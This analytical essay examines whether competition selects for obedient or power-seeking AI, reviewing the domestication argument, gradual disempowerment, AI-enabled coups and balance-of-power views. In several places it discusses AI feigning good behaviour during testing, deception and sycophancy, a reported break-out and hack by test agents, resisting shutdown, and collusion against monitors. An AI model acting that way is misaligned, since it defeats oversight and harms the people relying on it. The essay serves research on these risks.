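Liability gives companies a reason to be careful only up to a point. Suppose a shortcut saves a company $2 million a year but adds a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a disaster costing $5 billion. If the company would have to pay in full, the shortcut costs it an average of $5 million a year, so it should decline. But a company worth $500 million can lose at most $500 million, so its expected loss is only $500,000 a year and the shortcut is profitable. For a catastrophe large enough to ruin any firm, liability alone gives too little reason for care, and the case that markets select for obedient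 AI must rest on regulation or on buyers who refuse the product before a disaster happens.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI differs from these older technologies in two relevant ways. The first is its extremely wide range of uses. Nuclear regulators can study known failures, such as a loss of coolant, and guard the few steps that lead to a bomb. AI could cause disasters through bioweapons, concentrated political power, systems that seize resources, or risks nobody has yet thought of, and regulators would struggle to list them all in advance. Boudry and Friederich still see no reason why this range should favour selfishness, because many uses bring many rounds of testing and many kinds of requirement, all set by people with some foresight.

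AI systems are also opaque. Engineers understand how reactors and aircraft work, but often fail to anticipate what a deep learning system will do. The comparison with breeding helps Boudry and Friederich's case, since breeders worked for millennia without knowing about genes. But they acknowledge that it also illustrates the danger, because new varieties of potato have turned out poisonous after a dormant gene became active. They maintain that ignorance of a system's workings doesn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. I think that's right for traits that buyers can observe, but a selector's good intentions have no effect on whether a trait that buyers can't observe spreads.

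### Could an AI system feign docility?

Unlike a dog, a sufficiently capable AI system might know what its breeders want, and if it was already a little selfish, it could behave well during testing to avoid removal. Boudry and Friederich agree that selfish agents who understood their situation would try to subvert their own domestication. But they point out that such an agent has to be selfish already, so using its deception to explain why AI becomes selfish risks circular reasoning. They add that a properly Darwinian argument would need the deception to continue over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

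The charge of circularity works against the objection when feigned docility is used to explain where the first selfish agent comes from. But selection explains only why a trait becomes common, so the trait's origin always needs a separate explanation. The first selfish agent could come from human text, as Drexler's account allows, from a badly chosen training reward, or from instrumental reasoning, which Boudry and Friederich expressly leave outside their paper. It is not circular to say that, once such an agent exists, its ability to hide affects how often it is removed.

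A hidden trait spreads, though, only if agents that have it gain from what they do unobserved or avoid some penalty that honest agents incur. An agent that behaves exactly like its docile rivals and gains nothing when unobserved has the same sales and the same risk of removal as they do, so its share of the population doesn't change. Suppose honest agents report their mistakes and customers drop 3% of them each month, while feigning agents conceal theirs and customers drop only 1%. The ratio of feigning to honest agents then grows by about 2% a month, and the feigning type would need about 225 months, or nearly 19 years, to go from 1% of the population to half. That gives developers a long time to notice, which supports Boudry and Friederich. If an automated process reselected agents daily at the same rates, the same rise would take less than eight months.

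Their answer also depends on a narrow idea of what counts as Darwinian. If a developer gave all its users an AI with a concealed habit in a single update, Boudry and Friederich would correctly say that natural selection was not responsible, because the habit did not build up gradually, and they set such cases aside for that reason. Competition could still have contributed if it led the developer to release the update before finding the habit. Their paper is therefore a reply to the argument from natural selection and leaves open other routes from competition to power-seeking.

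### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in their 2026 article on evolvable AI that the domestication argument offers false reassurance. Breeders selected animals and plants for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which "may erode control", according to a figure caption published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry replied in his essay on the article that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades without making them any harder to control. His example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate, but a chess computer can only choose moves, so it couldn't evade control even if it had a reason to. An agent with a bank account and permission to write software has far more opportunities to do so.

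Müller and colleagues also objected that the argument assumes centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They thought this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answered that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders, and that varied preferences make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type. This is a good answer for traits that only some selectors like, but a weaker one for a trait such as being difficult to uninstall, which could help an agent persist whether its users wanted a tutor, a trader or a companion.

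The two sides disagree less about what happens after release. Müller and colleagues note that a docile model may reach platforms that select for engagement, or adversaries who select for offensive capability. Boudry accepts this and compares the results to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. He objects only to calling the products "selfish", because the harm comes from what people want. He attributes much of the deception that researchers have observed in language models to the models' ability to continue a story. He adds that developers respond by retraining the models, and cites Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

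Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026 along with a reply from Müller and colleagues. They defended their claims about deception and self-replication and appealed to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They argued that when the range of expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst outcome in that range.

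Later that month, Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also harm people. During the COVID pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He allows that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks might justify a special principle. This part of the dispute is about how to act under uncertainty, and neither side's position on it is evidence about which traits the market favours.

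Boudry distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to self-preservation, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems, though people call both "goals". He also argues that deception in the biological sense requires the deceiver to have something at stake, and that a deployed language model's future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. To the complaint that people will have to judge AI by its outward behaviour, he replies that breeders always judged animals that way.

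Boudry's claim about propagation seems too strong. If customers renew the agents that please them, and developers use customers' ratings to train the next version, a convincing falsehood can influence which agents survive and what their successors learn. Boudry himself attributes the sycophancy of current systems to what companies and consumers reward. An AI can also seek power without an evolved drive. Commenters on Boudry's essay raised the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents didn't need a lasting desire for power to gain unauthorized access. The incident is weak evidence about markets, since no customer had selected the agents for breaking out.

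### Systems that copy themselves

Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich grant that if such systems competed over many generations for computing time, money and other resources, they could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Domingos imagined a military version called Robotic Park, a walled jungle where millions of robots battle for control of the factory that builds their offspring. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out a rogue actor setting up something similar, or human error letting AI systems go feral. By 2026, Boudry thought it plausible that AI would go feral at some point. He supports banning self-replicating agents in the wild.

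Boudry disagrees with Müller's group about how near the danger is. The group had asked in an article whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. He expects drives for survival and dominance to require thousands or even millions of rounds of blind selection. That may be true if such drives have to develop from nothing, but a self-preserving habit that some agents had already picked up from human text could spread in far fewer rounds if it gave them even a modest advantage.

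Boudry thinks even feral AI would not mean the end of the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Parasites, too, rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that early humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas domesticated AI would help people hunt feral AI. This defence works only if the domesticated systems are about as capable as the feral ones and stay obedient during the hunt.

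Boudry and Friederich also argue that highly intelligent systems that escaped human control might plan their own evolution, so blind selection would never take over. That would undermine the prediction of animal-like selfishness, but it would also remove the human breeders whose preferences were the reason to expect obedience. AI systems that chose their own successors would protect people only if they valued what people value, and customers would no longer have a say in those values.

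## The case that competition gathers power without any AI seeking it

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether AI systems will keep obeying the people who use them. A third group of researchers thinks people could lose control even if every system obeys. They worry that firms and governments will hand decisions to AI for fear that their rivals will do it first. Each handover may suit whoever makes it, but the handovers together could leave people with little say over what the economy produces or how states behave.

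### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells several versions of one story. "Multipolar" means having several powerful actors instead of one. In the first version, competing technology companies sell software that studies a business's cash flow, work and internal communications, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads to nearly every industry. The most automated companies close deals fastest and begin to trade with one another. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities, together with robotic manufacturers, eventually form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it, and its last human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls this network a production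 web.

For a long time, people have little to complain about because goods are plentiful and cheap. This also makes it hard to bring an antitrust case against the companies, since antitrust policy judges them by how consumers fare. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely placating them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Production continues until it has used up something that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

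Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same because the pressure to produce remains. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries must do the same or decline. In the fourth, which starts with free bargaining software, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150.

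Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explains that in these processes the roles people fill and the structure of the market account for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms. Correcting one firm therefore achieves little, because another will take its place. Critch recommends making individual AI systems care about human survival, but also reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for firms to interact. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal for companies to compete at supplying regulation.

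Critch's stories illustrate an argument but are not evidence for it. They reach the same ending through different events, but he chose both the events and the ending. In 2024, he personally estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

In every version of the production web, the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that nobody fully understands, which also fits poorly with the claim that no AI needs to disobey. A company that truly served its shareholders would also automate and trade quickly, but it would spend the proceeds on what they wanted, and they would presumably want to survive. Critics have therefore read the production web as a story about disobedient AI.

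The best answer is that obedience comes in degrees, and boards may choose less of it. Suppose an automated chief executive consults its board every week, and the company loses contracts because of the delay. The board tells it to stop asking. It complies, and its decisions drift from the ones the board would have made. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the weekly meeting, but a company that kept it alone would lose contracts to the others. This explains a gradual loss of oversight fairly well, but it doesn't explain extinction, because a system that let its owners suffocate after they had asked for fewer meetings would be disobedient by any ordinary standard.

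### When automated firms would win

Critch assumes that automated companies outcompete the rest. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model of when they would. The model separates competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together as a firm grows. In the worked example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

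*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*c* / (1 + *m*),

where *L* is competence and *c* is coordination. The exponential term rises as workers divide up the job, then levels off. The division by 1 + *m* reflects the attention that each worker has to spread over more colleagues, and a high *c* offsets it.

Output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. When *c* is 0.75, the example's value for human specialists, the best size is 6. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. If *c* exceeds 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Raising competence makes firms of every size more productive but doesn't change which size is best. In the model, human employment changes gradually while AI replaces people inside mixed firms, but it can fall suddenly once all-AI firms outcompete human ones.

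This puts people in a stronger position than in Critch's story. A team of humans with complementary skills can beat AI that is more capable than the average person. Current AI systems also coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of language-model agents failed at 41–87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information in handoffs or checked each other's work poorly. They present their own results as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, and they leave open whether AI will ever cross the coordination threshold.

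Their model is about who does the work. Its worked example takes buyers' demand as given, and those buyers receive all the output, however few people the firms employ. Production would turn away from human needs only if people also lost their influence as buyers, citizens and owners.

### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how that could happen. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and these systems can't run without people. A company needs workers, who spend their wages, so other companies profit by making what workers want. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it can't neglect them entirely. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook, because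 every society so far has depended on people.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work, wages will disappear, and unless people receive money some other way, companies will earn more by supplying each other than by supplying people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose people's spending grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years, people buy about 2.4 times as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to just under 10%. In absolute disempowerment, automated firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimate that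 there is roughly a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years.

Workers also supply savings, so an economy could automate most jobs and still depend on workers for investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models when automation can pay for its own expansion. Suppose this expansion takes $100 billion of investment a year, and machines earn their owners $200 billion, of which the owners reinvest 30%. That provides $60 billion, so the other $40 billion must come from elsewhere, such as workers' pension funds. If the expansion still took $100 billion a year, the owners could fund all of it once the machines earned about $333 billion.

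Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated forces would remove that check and make protest easier to suppress. Taxes on AI profits would make the government less dependent on its citizens' work. The closest existing cases are rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to the public.

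Harmful cultural ideas have had a natural limit, because an idea that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. But AI systems could create and spread ideas without human hosts. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

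Losses in one of these systems can also spread to the others. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend those profits lobbying for weaker regulation, which then brings them more profit. The tobacco industry spent money on such lobbying for decades.

This argument depends only partly on competition. People lose their leverage because AI can replace them, which would also be true under a single company or government. Competition affects whether anyone can decline to replace people with AI, as in Hendrycks's account of delegation. Kulveit and colleagues see the same pressure on states, since a country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind one that doesn't.

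### Gathering power on a principal's behalf

People might try to keep their influence by having obedient AI gather it for them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) set out what this would require. For any strategy that AI systems serving nobody could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources must have a matching strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is money, equipment or standing that the group can later use for whatever it decides it wants. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99% of the world's resources and have obedient AI can expect to keep roughly that share of influence.

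But their AI would also have to accumulate as many resources as a rogue system does. A rogue system that buys land, power stations and chip factories will gain more power than an assistant that only answers email. In a comment on his post, Christiano gave the example of a user asking an AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want."

Who is seeking power depends on whether the agent was told to gather it. The university's booking agent seeks power when it hoards computing credits unasked. But if the university tells it to make sure that no rival can ever leave its physicists short of computing time, the agent is following instructions when it hoards, and the university is seeking power. Other universities lose the same computing time in both cases.

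A customer who fears its rivals may pay extra for an agent that gathers power on the customer's behalf, and a vendor whose agents refuse will lose the sale. Boudry and Friederich expect customers to reject selfish AI, and they may be right about agents that gather power for themselves, but these agents gather it for the buyer. Their advantage *s* in the spread condition then comes from buyers who know what they are getting, so greater transparency would not reduce it. Intense rivalry makes buyers more likely to ask for such agents, because a buyer with no rivals has less to fear from using AI that doesn't gather power.

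The strategy-stealing assumption can fail in several ways:

- Some goals are easier to give to an AI system than others. A developer can check whether a system made money this quarter, but can't easily check whether it protected what its owner will care about in fifty years. The most effective systems may then be the ones with crude goals.
- People need food, water and air, so they can't copy a rival that is willing to ruin all three.
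- Copying works best when the parties compete for shares of a fixed total. If a rival threatens to destroy something that people value and it doesn't, making the same threat back gains them nothing.
- A persuasive system may simply talk people out of their resources. Christiano also worries that some people will hand theirs to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, argued that an AI system that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand a subtle long-term strategy. A rogue system isn't bound by those mistakes and can exploit them. Christiano answered that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, such as wanting to make money and stay in control of it. Dai replied that Christiano had earlier described much narrower requests, such as scheduling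 an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that the AI seemed safe because of the narrow reading and competitive because of the broad one. Christiano said that the narrow requests belonged to stages of training, and that the finished system would understand resources as well as any unaligned AI.

Dai's worry applies to ordinary customers too. An agent that only handles a single appointment is easy to supervise, but it won't protect its user from a rival with a ten-year plan. An agent with its own ten-year plan might, but the user will struggle to tell which of the agent's purchases serve that plan.

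### Could people stop it?

An owner who still controls a company can order it to restore human review, pay out its profits or close. Critch would reply that this changes only which companies carry on the process, because customers would move to firms that didn't stop. That is a good reply when restraint is expensive. But if feeding and housing everyone takes a small part of a much larger output, a company that contributes its share may lose very little ground to its rivals. Formal models of markets are needed to work out how quickly small differences in reinvestment add up.

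Governments could also order everyone to stop. A few of them have authority over most of the leading AI companies, and they have regulated industries over much smaller dangers than extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn them of an approaching catastrophe, and leaders would have the same reason for restraint that has so far kept them from nuclear war. This is a strong objection to the production web's ending, but a weaker one to a slow loss of influence, because the change in any given year may look too small to justify stopping it.

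The public might act before its leaders do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says that Kulveit and colleagues model feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. He expects people to organise, fight over AI and change course, perhaps long before the technology is advanced enough to displace them. He reasons that people respond to what they believe is coming, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

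His criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and revolution, but they argue that each loses force once employers and governments no longer need the people involved, so the timing of resistance is crucial. Dockworkers can bargain over how their port automates if they strike while it still needs them, but not ten years after its last crane has gone driverless. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect early conflict, but the people who want to slow down might not win it.

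#### Keeping income with people

A further objection is that automation makes society richer, so people can live on dividends or public payments. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that the returns from automating labour have to go somewhere, that governments can redistribute them to people who lose their jobs, and that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares such policies at several stages, from AI as a tool to the automation of every essential task. A fully automated economy could also still produce what people want. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) considers an economy with no human workers or managers that maximises output weighted by the prices people will pay. He draws on the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, whose mathematics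 is generally credited with showing that competing agents making local decisions can pursue such an objective most efficiently. But market prices reflect people's wants only as far as they have money to spend, so whose wants the economy serves depends on who receives the income. McAllester also asks whether automated pursuit of this objective might develop weaknesses as the economy evolves.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. If citizens live on government payments instead of funding the government, they lose the influence that funding it gave them, and the government gains power over them. Owning shares may not be enough to prevent this either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

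*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison with rentier states to argue that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services. But both are monarchies whose citizens can't vote their rulers out. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. These cases suggest that redistribution can keep people comfortable, but that whether they keep power depends on the institutions they have before the money arrives.

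#### Binding every firm at once

Regulation seems a natural remedy when any firm that acts alone would lose out to its rivals. If the law requires a person to approve every contract above $1 million, all firms bear the cost and none gains by skipping the check. Kulveit and colleagues support rules of this kind, along with limits on what AI systems may own and progressive taxes on the revenue they generate, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, perhaps by having a human approver sign whatever the system proposes.

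The rule also applies only within one country. In Critch's third version, companies move to countries with looser rules, and those countries boom. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the most powerful economies are the ones whose people have the least influence. This isn't inevitable. Critch cites policy research showing that industries have sometimes competed to raise safety standards, or converged on middling ones. A large country can also apply its rules to everything sold there, so a company that moved abroad would still have to follow them to sell in that country.

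Such leverage lasts only while the country's buyers matter to the companies, and it does little to restrain a rival's army. For military AI, Kulveit and colleagues propose international coordination, which requires governments to trust each other's promises or accept an authority that can enforce them. An authority that could bind every firm and state would end the race, but it would have no rivals to check its power.

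## The case that rivalry limits power and monopoly is the danger

Some people fear an authority that would end the AI race more than they fear the race itself. They expect AI systems, and the firms and governments that use them, to restrain one another as long as several are about equally strong. They can accept that many of these systems will seek power, because they care mainly about how much power any one system can get. In their view, the worst outcome is a system, company or ruler without an equal.

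### How rivals could restrain one another

Bostrom (2014) described "superpowers" that a superintelligent system might have, such as overwhelming skill at hacking or strategic planning. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of the world, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pointed out that whether a system has a superpower depends on its competitors. For example, a system that finds software flaws a thousand times faster than any person might break into almost any network today, but it would find few openings in networks whose owners had spent a year repairing them with equally fast systems.

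Drexler expects each advanced AI system to have many peers. Developers can run the same design many times, train it on different data and give it different jobs, so the world's AI systems together should far exceed any one of them. He concludes that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent agents that don't share human values. To prepare, people would run simulated contests between attacking and defending AI systems, deploy the best defences early, and watch for anyone building up dangerous physical capabilities. But somebody would have to run the surveillance and decide when to intervene. If a single government did so, it would hold the kind of unchecked power that rivalry is supposed to prevent.

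The explainer *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* attributes to the economist Robin Hanson the view that competition and liability will limit the harm from AI systems as they do the harm from companies. If a university's booking agent pads its orders, the university can switch vendors and sue for the overcharge. This gives the vendor a reason to serve the university well even if it doesn't care about the university's work in physics, just as a baker has a reason to make good bread even if he doesn't care about the people who eat it.

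Hanson also thinks it matters more that AI systems obey the same law as humans than that they have human values. He compares people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need neighbours who respect their property. If AI systems use the same property law to keep the peace among themselves, an AI system that robs people weakens a law that also protects it.

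Peter Salib, a law professor, wants to extend that law to AI. In episode 44 of AXRP (2025), he argued that keeping AI systems as the property of their owners or makers, as we do now, probably increases the risk of catastrophe. He would let sufficiently capable systems make contracts, hold property and bring claims when others unreasonably interfere with them. An AI system that can keep what it earns has something to lose from a war. Suppose it could seize assets worth $10 million but would lose $4 million in fighting and damage, for a net gain of $6 million. If trading with the owners earns it $1 million a year, trade is more profitable than seizure after six years. But if AI learns to make nearly everything those people sell, and the trade shrinks to $50,000 a year, trade takes 120 years to match that gain. Property rights would also give AI systems a lawful way to accumulate power.

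Even without trade, groups with incompatible aims often stop short of destroying each other because destruction takes a lot of effort and resources. Humans could perhaps eradicate jellyfish if they made it a priority, but swimmers find it easier to get out of the water. Companies that sell the same goods usually do better by finding new customers than by spending everything to ruin a competitor. Wiping out an opponent also tends to get harder as it goes on, since the survivors hide or retaliate. A more capable AI system could defeat people more easily, but it could also avoid them or trade with them more easily, so we can't predict which it would choose from its capability alone.

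Such examples can make coexistence look safer than it is, because a count of present-day relations omits groups that were wiped out. People have also destroyed many rainforest species because they wanted the land, without hostility towards the species.

### When one competitor pulls ahead

These restraints work only if no competitor becomes much stronger than the rest. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* objects that customers can't switch to another product once the first one has dismantled the army and the courts. Hanson isn't worried about an AI coup because he expects AI to improve through many small advances in many places. If progress instead comes in a few large jumps, whoever makes one could gain a decisive lead. Drexler also allows that a developer whose private tools steeply accelerate its progress could get far ahead of its competitors.

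A moderate acceleration in one country's growth might be enough to upset the balance of power. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar change could take a country that now produces 15% to about 95%. The balance would shift much less if several countries accelerated at nearly the same time. Weapons can also preserve a balance between countries whose economies have grown unequally. North Korea's economy is about one-twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

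The competitor that pulls ahead could be a small group of people with obedient AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do their work. A head of state might replace them with systems loyal only to him, or a developer might build secret loyalties into systems that an army later buys. A few people with sole access to the best models could also plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else could.

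Competition among developers does most to prevent sole access. If six companies sell models of similar ability, the managers of one can't count on outwitting a legislature that uses another company's model. Competition does less to restrain a head of state, because having a dozen suppliers for his army doesn't limit his power if they all build robots that obey him without question. It might even strengthen his position, since a supplier that insists on robots that refuse unlawful orders could lose the contract to one that doesn't. With more developers, more people could plant secret loyalties, although each would reach fewer systems.

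Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent bodies access to advanced capabilities, training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and inspecting them for hidden loyalties. These measures would divide power within governments and companies as well as between them. A country could have a very competitive AI industry without any of these measures.

### An AI system with its own control problem

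An AI system might also have its own reasons not to seek power. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2017) responds to Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. He argues that such a machine would face the same problem as the people who built it, because it could gain power only by creating something it couldn't control.

His model starts from the "jungle" of Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), an economy in which the strong simply take what they want from the weak. People are ranked by strength *s* from 0 to 1, and the person at rank *s* holds resources *f*(*s*). An AI system starts with no strength and can reach strength *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*). Since more resources mean more paperclips, it chooses *y* to maximise

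∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*).

The integral is everything held by people weaker than *y*. The system keeps gaining strength until overtaking the next person would use more resources than that person holds. Suppose people hold 100 units, spread evenly. If reaching strength *y* uses 40*y*² units, the system takes everything and has 60 units left. If it uses 100*y*² units, the system stops at *y* = 0.5, having taken 50 units and used 25. Even in a jungle, a machine whose only goal is paperclips may leave half the world's resources alone because taking more would use more than it gained.

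Gans then assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specific goals, and that improving its power requires a specialist in accumulating power. This specialist would have a different goal from the paperclip maker, seek more resources than the paperclip maker owns, and be stronger. It would therefore take the paperclip maker's resources, leaving it with no paperclips. A paperclip maker that foresees this will never switch the specialist on. It can safely use a research system, which has no power of its own and won't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason. The AI systems in the model therefore acquire resources only through voluntary trade, so they can't make people worse off.

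Gans considers two ways around this result. The paperclip maker could give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. He doubts that this would work, because the specialist could never confirm that it had finished and might keep gathering power in case the paperclip maker needed more. Alternatively, a system could improve itself without becoming a different entity or changing its original goal. Gans leaves open whether this is possible, and if it is, his reassurance fails. For instance, a paperclip maker might train a copy of itself in strategy while the copy kept the goal of making paperclips.

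The result also depends on the AI system being certain to lose control if it builds the specialist. Suppose the system expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it holds back, a million if it builds the specialist and keeps control, and none if it loses control. If it cares only about the average number, it should build the specialist whenever it thinks the chance of keeping control is above 0.1%.

Gans's model includes only one AI system besides those it creates, and nobody can form coalitions. Competition would weaken that system's reason to hold back. If another system is about to switch on a specialist that will take everything, holding back won't save any paperclips. Human developers already face this problem, and many of them keep building more powerful AI while warning that people could lose control of it. Gans's argument therefore gives little support to the case for rivalry, because an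 AI system without competitors has the strongest reason to hold back.

### What unlimited rivalry removes

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom warned that competition could preserve a balance of power among intelligent beings and still eliminate everything that makes their lives worth living. Play, art and friendship take time and resources. If a being that works constantly can outcompete one that stops to enjoy music, and both can copy themselves, the music lovers may disappear even if nobody conquers them. Bostrom imagined uploaded minds handing over one mental function after another to specialised software until nobody was conscious. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits help beings survive and multiply.

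Assadi calls the general case an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. In his speculative example, space settlers who use some of their resources for anything except multiplying and claiming territory gradually lose out to those who don't.

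In this example, a balance of power can stop any one settler from ruling the galaxy, but it doesn't stop competition from making acquisitive settlers more common. The acquisitive type has a positive advantage *s* in the spread condition, and rivals that are just as acquisitive have no reason to remove that advantage. Rivalry could therefore make power-seeking universal, even as it keeps each power-seeker weak.

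Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defence could each prevent an evolutionary future. He finds it hard to see what else could. If nothing else can, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three are missing. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination given that, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage given both. The lower bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. For the bound to fall below 1% with equal odds at each step, each safeguard would have to be about 79% likely, given that the earlier ones are missing. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figure, and he adds that the result must be lowered to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct or AI seizes power first.

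People who fear monopoly have good reason to dislike the first safeguard. Assadi himself quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to compare itself with. It could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Hanson has suggested that a world government might decay for lack of competition, as old companies and legal systems sometimes do.

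Many actors can coordinate without a single ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey ended overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They needed no outside enforcer, partly because a fisher could easily see if someone else was in his spot. Governments would find it much harder to see whether a rival was secretly training an AI system they had all agreed not to build.

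An advantage for defence would let people keep practices that don't help them compete. Before ocean-going ships, for example, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farmers. Suppose two neighbouring countries each produce 100 units a year. The first spends 30 on its army and the rest on living well, while the second spends 80 on its army. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, the first country is safe, because 80 is less than 90. If the attacker needs only twice as many, the first country must spend at least 40 or risk being conquered. If equal forces are enough, it must spend about as much as its neighbour, which leaves little for living well. The defences that Drexler recommends could therefore reduce how much every other country has to give up to survive, as well as stop a conqueror.

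### Would AI rivals stay rivals?

The balance-of-power argument also depends on AI systems not combining against people. Drexler examines when they might collude in giving people deceptive answers. Collusion is easier when the systems are few, have similar histories and goals, deal with each other repeatedly, and can see what the others do. It is harder when there are many different systems and a single defector can ruin the plan. He therefore recommends having several systems propose answers and a varied group of others criticise those answers, with no memory carried over between problems.

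Variety among the critics is essential. If each of ten critics has a 30% chance of reporting a deceptive answer, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 97%. If all ten are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is still 30%, and adding more copies doesn't raise it.

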